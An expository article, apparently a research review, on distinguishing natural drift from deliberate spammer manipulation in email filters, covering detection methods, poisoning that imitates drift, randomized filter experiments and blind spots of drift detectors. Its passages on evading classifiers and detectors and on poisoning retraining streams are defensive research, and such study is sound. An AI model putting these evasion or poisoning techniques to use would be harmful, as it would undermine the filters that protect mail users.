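A tester can compare a clean filter with a contaminated one because a simulation records which samples the attacker supplied. Live mail has no such record, so the manipulation flag is unknown. The operator still needs to judge whether spammers are manipulating the data, because the right response depends on it. If spam has changed naturally, retraining on recent messages should work until spam changes again. If spammers chose the new words to get past the filter, they will probably choose others once it has retrained.

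### Why the messages alone cannot settle it

Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 10% of spam in March and 16% in June. Its overall frequency f depends on three unknowns: the share a of spam that spammers manipulated, the word's frequency u in the manipulated spam, and its frequency b in the rest.

f = a u + (1 − a) b

Many combinations give 16%:

| Share manipulated | Word in manipulated spam | Word in the rest | Word in all spam |
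|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 73% | 13% | 16% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| 100% | 16% | – | 16% |

The first row is pure drift. In the third, spammers padded a tenth of their messages and the rest stayed as they were in March. Collecting more mail would make the 16% estimate more precise but would not show which row is true.

If the tester assumes that unmanipulated spam has not changed since March, the manipulated share is a = 0.06/(u − 0.10). Because u cannot exceed 100%, spammers must have manipulated at least 6.7% of the spam. Without that assumption, any share from 0% to 100% fits the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about deployed models in general, that a tester cannot identify the source of a change in the features from the change alone.

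Looking at whole messages helps only a little. An analyst might find that a tenth of June's spam forms a distinct group, and that 70% of the group contains "invoice". That would rule out an even rise in the word's use across all spam. But the group could be a new fake-invoice scam whose senders never thought about the filter.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, prove a similar result for US health insurance companies, which receive more government money when they report more diagnoses. If nobody knows how many customers are ill, a company's reported rate is consistent with anything from complete honesty to every reported case being false. The company with the higher reported rate may not even be the one that exaggerates more. In one example, a company with a true rate of 5% reports 10%, while another with a true rate of 12% reports about 14%.

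Chang and colleagues show that the companies can still be ranked by their willingness to exaggerate, by estimating what each would have reported for the same customers. This requires that all companies face the same rewards and costs, and that the recorded facts about customers explain every other relevant difference. An email analyst could similarly compare spam campaigns that sell the same product in the same month. If one uses far more innocent words than the others, that campaign is the most likely to be manipulating its messages. The ranking would not measure how much spam is manipulated, and it would not detect manipulation if every campaign padded its messages equally.

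### Timing relative to filter updates

If spammers use a word to influence the filter, they should drop it soon after it stops working. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), looked for this pattern in 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected since 1998. They ran every message through six releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points for suspicious features, and compared how common each spamming technique was before and after a release first included a rule against it.

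Most spamming techniques became less common. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Others increased, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

The declines are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem, because people write rules against techniques that are common at the time, and a passing fashion would fade afterwards anyway. Every release except the oldest best matched spam from the year before its publication, as one would expect if its rules were based on recent spam. The use of HTML code to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin first included rules against it in June 2004. Spammers may have been reacting to other filters, or the technique may already have been going out of use.

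A comparison group would help separate manipulation from natural change. Suppose words penalized by a new rule fall from 16% to 9% of spam, while equally common words without one fall from 16% to 13%. The extra fall of 4 percentage points is the estimated effect of the rule, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed alike. If spammers replace the penalized words with words from the comparison group, the estimate is too high.

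A technique may still be manipulation even if spammers keep using it after a new filter rule is introduced. Guerra and colleagues found several generations of spam circulating at once. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best match for about 60% of messages, and older releases were the best match for the rest. Some spammers were probably using old software or did not know that filters had caught up with them.

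### Comparisons with spam traps and legitimate mail

A spam trap without a filter shows what spammers send before filtering. If "invoice" becomes more common in the spam that reaches users but not in the trap, the filter may be stopping more of the spam without the word. If the word becomes more common in both places, the cause could be drift or manipulation, because a spammer may send the same padded message to every address. The comparison assumes that the trap receives the same kinds of spam as real users and that spammers do not recognize it.

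Changes in spam traps can look like changes in spam. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied 5.5 million messages from the archive that Guerra and colleagues had used. Spam volume rose sharply in 2006. The archive's owner attributed this to one trap that accepted mail for any name at its domain and received growing numbers of duplicates. He disabled that address after 2006.

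This may affect a result reported by Guerra and colleagues. The SpamAssassin release of January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They concluded that spammers had quickly abandoned the tactics it detected. The loss of that one address could explain part of the drop, unless their copy of the archive excluded the duplicates.

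Wang and colleagues also found that the main topics of spam changed more often after 2004. They suggest that spammers were keeping up with people's interests, and that the changes also made filtering harder. The topics alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

If "invoice" becomes more common in legitimate mail and spam at the same time, the two increases may share a cause, such as a tax deadline. But a spammer who imitates legitimate mail will also follow its changes. The imitation should lag behind the original, and weekly figures may show a lag that is too short to see in monthly ones. A rise in spam alone is also ambiguous, because it could come from a new scam with its own vocabulary rather than from manipulation.

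### Features the attacker cannot probe

An attacker who learns by sending test messages can discover only what affects the filter's visible decisions. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use this to detect attacks. They describe adversarial drift as change that affects only malicious samples, depends on the classifier in use and makes it perform worse. Their method has four steps:

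1. Rank the features by how informative they are, and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train one classifier on each set. The first makes all the visible decisions, and the second stays hidden.
3. Track how often the two disagree, and raise an alarm if the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its level in training.
4. Label some recent samples. If accuracy has fallen, retrain both classifiers.

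For example, suppose legitimate samples have two features equal to 1 and malicious samples have both equal to 0. If the visible classifier uses only the first feature, an attacker can learn to change it to 1. Probing that classifier won't reveal that the second feature matters too, so the altered samples will tend to make the visible and hidden classifiers disagree.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the method with simulated attacks on four data sets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing web pages, and handwritten digits. On the phishing data, a classifier that was never retrained averaged 68.9% accuracy over a stream of 20,000 samples, with the attack starting halfway. Their method reached 90.1% or 91.3%, depending on how it divided the features when retraining, and needed labels for less than 5% of the samples. A detector with labels for every sample reached 93.8%. An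 earlier detector that looked for samples near the classifier's boundary missed the attack because the simulated attacker avoided that region.

All legitimate samples in these experiments came from one unchanging pool, so the results show that the method can detect an attack but not that it can tell one from natural drift. A new kind of legitimate newsletter could make the two classifiers disagree and lower accuracy, just as an attack does, and so trigger the alarm and pass the check. Even with stable legitimate data, one version of the method signalled seven drifts on the digits when there had been five attacks.

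A tester could run the missing control by letting the legitimate mail drift with no attack and counting the alarms. On live data, the labels from the fourth step would help because they show whether the disagreements come mainly from legitimate mail or from spam. The method also relies on the attacker learning through probes, but a spammer who copies whole passages from real business mail would change the hidden features as well.

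### Poisoning that imitates drift

When a classifier retrains on new data, an attacker can inject samples that look like a natural change. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, acknowledge that nobody can know in advance whether a change is real drift or an attack. They therefore assume that real drift becomes steadily more common, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small share of the data.

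The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to reconstruct the samples it receives. Its reconstruction error rises when the data change. The detector tracks the trend in this error across small batches and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme samples during training and can switch off inputs that look corrupted.

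Korycki and Krawczyk tried it on six artificial and six real data streams, including network intrusions and attacks by infected household devices. They either gave 5% to 25% of samples a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 short bursts of artificial data. With wrong labels, classifiers that relied on any of five standard detectors became much less accurate as the share grew, while the new detector prevented any sharp decline even at 25%. (Their summary score is harder to interpret, because its formula measures loss but they treat higher values as better.)

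Korycki and Krawczyk's first experiment injects random wrong labels, which are a mild form of attack. They themselves stress that poisoning differs from such noise because an attacker designs it to do damage. Email can also violate their assumption, since poisoning can grow slowly from week to week, as real drift does, and natural change can be brief, as with a burst of Christmas mail.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, instead assume that manipulated samples tend to lie where real data are rare. Their detector therefore compares both individual samples and whole groups with the training data. The assumption is less likely to hold for a spammer who imitates ordinary mail closely.

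### Filter variants assigned at random

An experiment can provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Researchers in "performative" prediction study models whose outputs affect the data they later receive. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) distinguishes drift that depends on the model from drift that does not, and counts the contest between attackers and detectors as an example of model-dependent drift.

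*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) detects drift caused by a model's own predictions by temporarily replacing them with an arbitrary pattern. The method divides the range of one feature into bands, assigns alternate bands to different classes, and swaps the assignments at regular intervals. If predictions influence future data, samples in a band should become more or less common depending on its current assignment, whereas natural drift should not follow the swaps.

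In the simulations closest to spam filtering, a prediction made similar samples rarer, as when spammers abandon a message that the filter blocks. The method detected a weak effect of this kind in half of the runs and one ten times stronger in all of them. It also raised false alarms in 10% of runs with no effect, although the significance level was 1%. It handled simulated natural drift well in most other tests, but it can fail if samples drift from one band to another between swaps.

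All the feedback in these tests was artificial because the researchers knew of no real data set with a confirmed effect of this kind. The method failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also requires deliberate misclassification, which few email users would accept.

An email operator could run a gentler experiment with two good filters, one of which ignores the word "invoice", and assign each sending network to one of them at random. Natural drift should affect both groups alike. If "invoice" becomes rarer in spam from the networks facing the filter that ignores it, senders were probably using the word because of its effect on the filter. Assigning recipients to filters at random would work less well, because a spammer who sends one message to a million addresses faces both filters and will adapt to the mixture.

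Random assignment is essential because a filter's ordinary decisions depend on the messages. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain this for predictions that affect outcomes, such as a refused loan that helps to bankrupt the applicant. Refused applicants may do worse because of the refusal or because they were in trouble already. They also estimate how many cases such an experiment needs. If an outcome has probability α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, the number per group is

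N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The chi-squared test for a single word can be used to calculate how many messages are needed to detect a change in how often the word appears. With about 240 spam messages per group, the test would detect a fall from 16% to 10% about half the time. A fall from 16% to 14% would require about 2,450 per group for the same chance of detection. Doubling these numbers raises that chance to roughly 80%. Messages from one network are not independent, so a real experiment would need many networks as well as many messages.

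The experiment measures only how spammers respond to the difference between the two filters. If they pad their mail to get past another provider's filter, the padding will appear equally in both groups and look like natural drift. An operator also has to plan the comparison early, because unbiased data are hard to obtain once a model starts to influence outcomes (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026).

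### Changes that drift detectors miss

All of this evidence depends on first noticing a change. Many drift detectors compare the data in two time windows, and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changes these detectors miss. If both windows slide forward and have the same length, the detector misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. For example, a detector that compares this week with last week will not detect that spammers send padded messages only on Mondays, if every Monday is alike. It could still detect the change in the first week of the campaign.

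A detector with a fixed reference window can miss a repeating pattern whose average matches the reference period. Hinder and colleagues confirmed nearly all of their predictions on artificial data, even though their statistical test easily detected the same changes when the windows did not fit the pattern.

Using several window lengths reduces the problem, because a pattern that escapes both 7-day and 10-day windows has to repeat every day. The blind spots can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues wanted to detect leaks in a water supply network but not the normal weekly cycle of demand. Windows of one day raised alarms at weekends, while windows of one week mainly detected the leak. An email operator could use one-week windows to ignore the difference between workdays and weekends, but would then need another check for attacks that follow the same weekly cycle.

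Attackers can also target a detector directly. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a drift detector selects the most unusual programs each month for a human analyst, so malware has to fool the classifier without looking unusual enough to be selected. Larger alterations to the malware generally helped against the classifier alone, but against one of the detectors they could make the malware more conspicuous and reduce overall success. Adding more poisoned samples could have a similar effect.

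The results depended strongly on how the detector measured unfamiliarity, so a tester cannot assume either that an attack on the classifier will get past the detector or that the detector will catch it. The tester should report how many attack samples get past both. The detector may also flag natural samples, so an alarm does not show whether a sample was manipulated.

### Spam written with language models

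Spam written by large language models is a difficult case for the definition of manipulation. Researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda Networks estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing about 51% of spam, but only about 14% of emails in which a fraudster impersonates a colleague or business partner. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. The researchers thought attackers were testing different wordings to get past defences and to persuade more people to click.

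Changing a message counts as manipulation here only if the purpose is to evade the filter. A spammer who uses a chatbot to correct his English wants to convince the reader, and would correct it even if no filter existed. A spammer who asks the chatbot for a thousand versions of an advertisement so that the filter cannot recognize the copies is manipulating the data, though the messages may look much the same in both cases.

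Legitimate writers took up language models in the same period, after the same products came out, which suggests that much of the change in spam is natural. The estimate for spam is higher than the late-2024 estimates for press releases and job postings, but the dates and methods differ. Even a real gap would not prove evasion, since spammers write in bulk, often in a foreign language, and have more to gain from text that takes little effort to write.

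Spammers' reactions to a filter would be better evidence. A tester could randomly assign two filters, only one of which recognizes reworded copies. Spammers who reword messages to evade filters should react differently to the two, while those who only want better English should react the same way to both. Without such an experiment, a tester can treat AI-written spam as drift in one test and as manipulation in another, and report both results.

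Suppose a filter missed 5% of spam before language models became common. Now half of all spam is AI-written, and the filter misses 15% of that half and still 5% of the rest, so it misses 10% overall. The increase of 5 percentage points is due entirely to drift if AI-written spam counts as natural change, and entirely to the attack if it counts as manipulation. The overall miss rate is 10% either way, so a designer who only needs to know how much spam gets through does not have to decide which it is.

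### Legitimate senders who adapt to filters

Newsletter senders also adapt to filters, by avoiding suspicious words and authenticating their mail, so natural drift depends partly on the classifier. This is a fair objection to treating the baseline as independent of the filter. It also means that an experiment can show that senders respond to a filter without showing that they intend to mislead it.

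*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of response to a classifier. "Gaming" changes the prediction but not the true class, and "improvement" changes the true class. A company that stops mailing people who never subscribed is improving, because its messages are no longer spam. A legitimate newsletter that drops the word "free" is gaming by this definition, because its true class doesn't change. Its manipulation flag stays false, though, because the flag is true only if the change is also intended to mislead the classifier.

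The tester can keep this definition and make the baseline depend on the filter as well as the month. The archive should then record which filter and threshold were in use when each message arrived. Legitimate senders had adapted to the filter in use at the time, so replaying their mail through a very different filter may overstate that filter's long-term false positive rate.

Suppose a month's legitimate mail contains 1,000 newsletters and 4,000 other messages. A new filter blocks 3% of the newsletters and 0.1% of the rest, which makes 34 false positives, or 0.68%. If the senders of half the blocked newsletters then reword them so that they get through, 19 false positives remain, or 0.38%. The first figure applies to the weeks after the filter is introduced, and the second to a later period, assuming senders respond this way. A tester should report both, and should assume this response only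 from bulk senders, who are more likely than private individuals to monitor whether their mail arrives.

An attack can indirectly cause some of the drift in legitimate mail. For example, it may lead the operator to make the filter stricter, and newsletter senders may change their wording in response. A comparison of drift and attack that uses the same legitimate mail with and without the attack leaves out this effect. To include it, the tester can simulate the senders' response separately for the filter the operator would run in each case.
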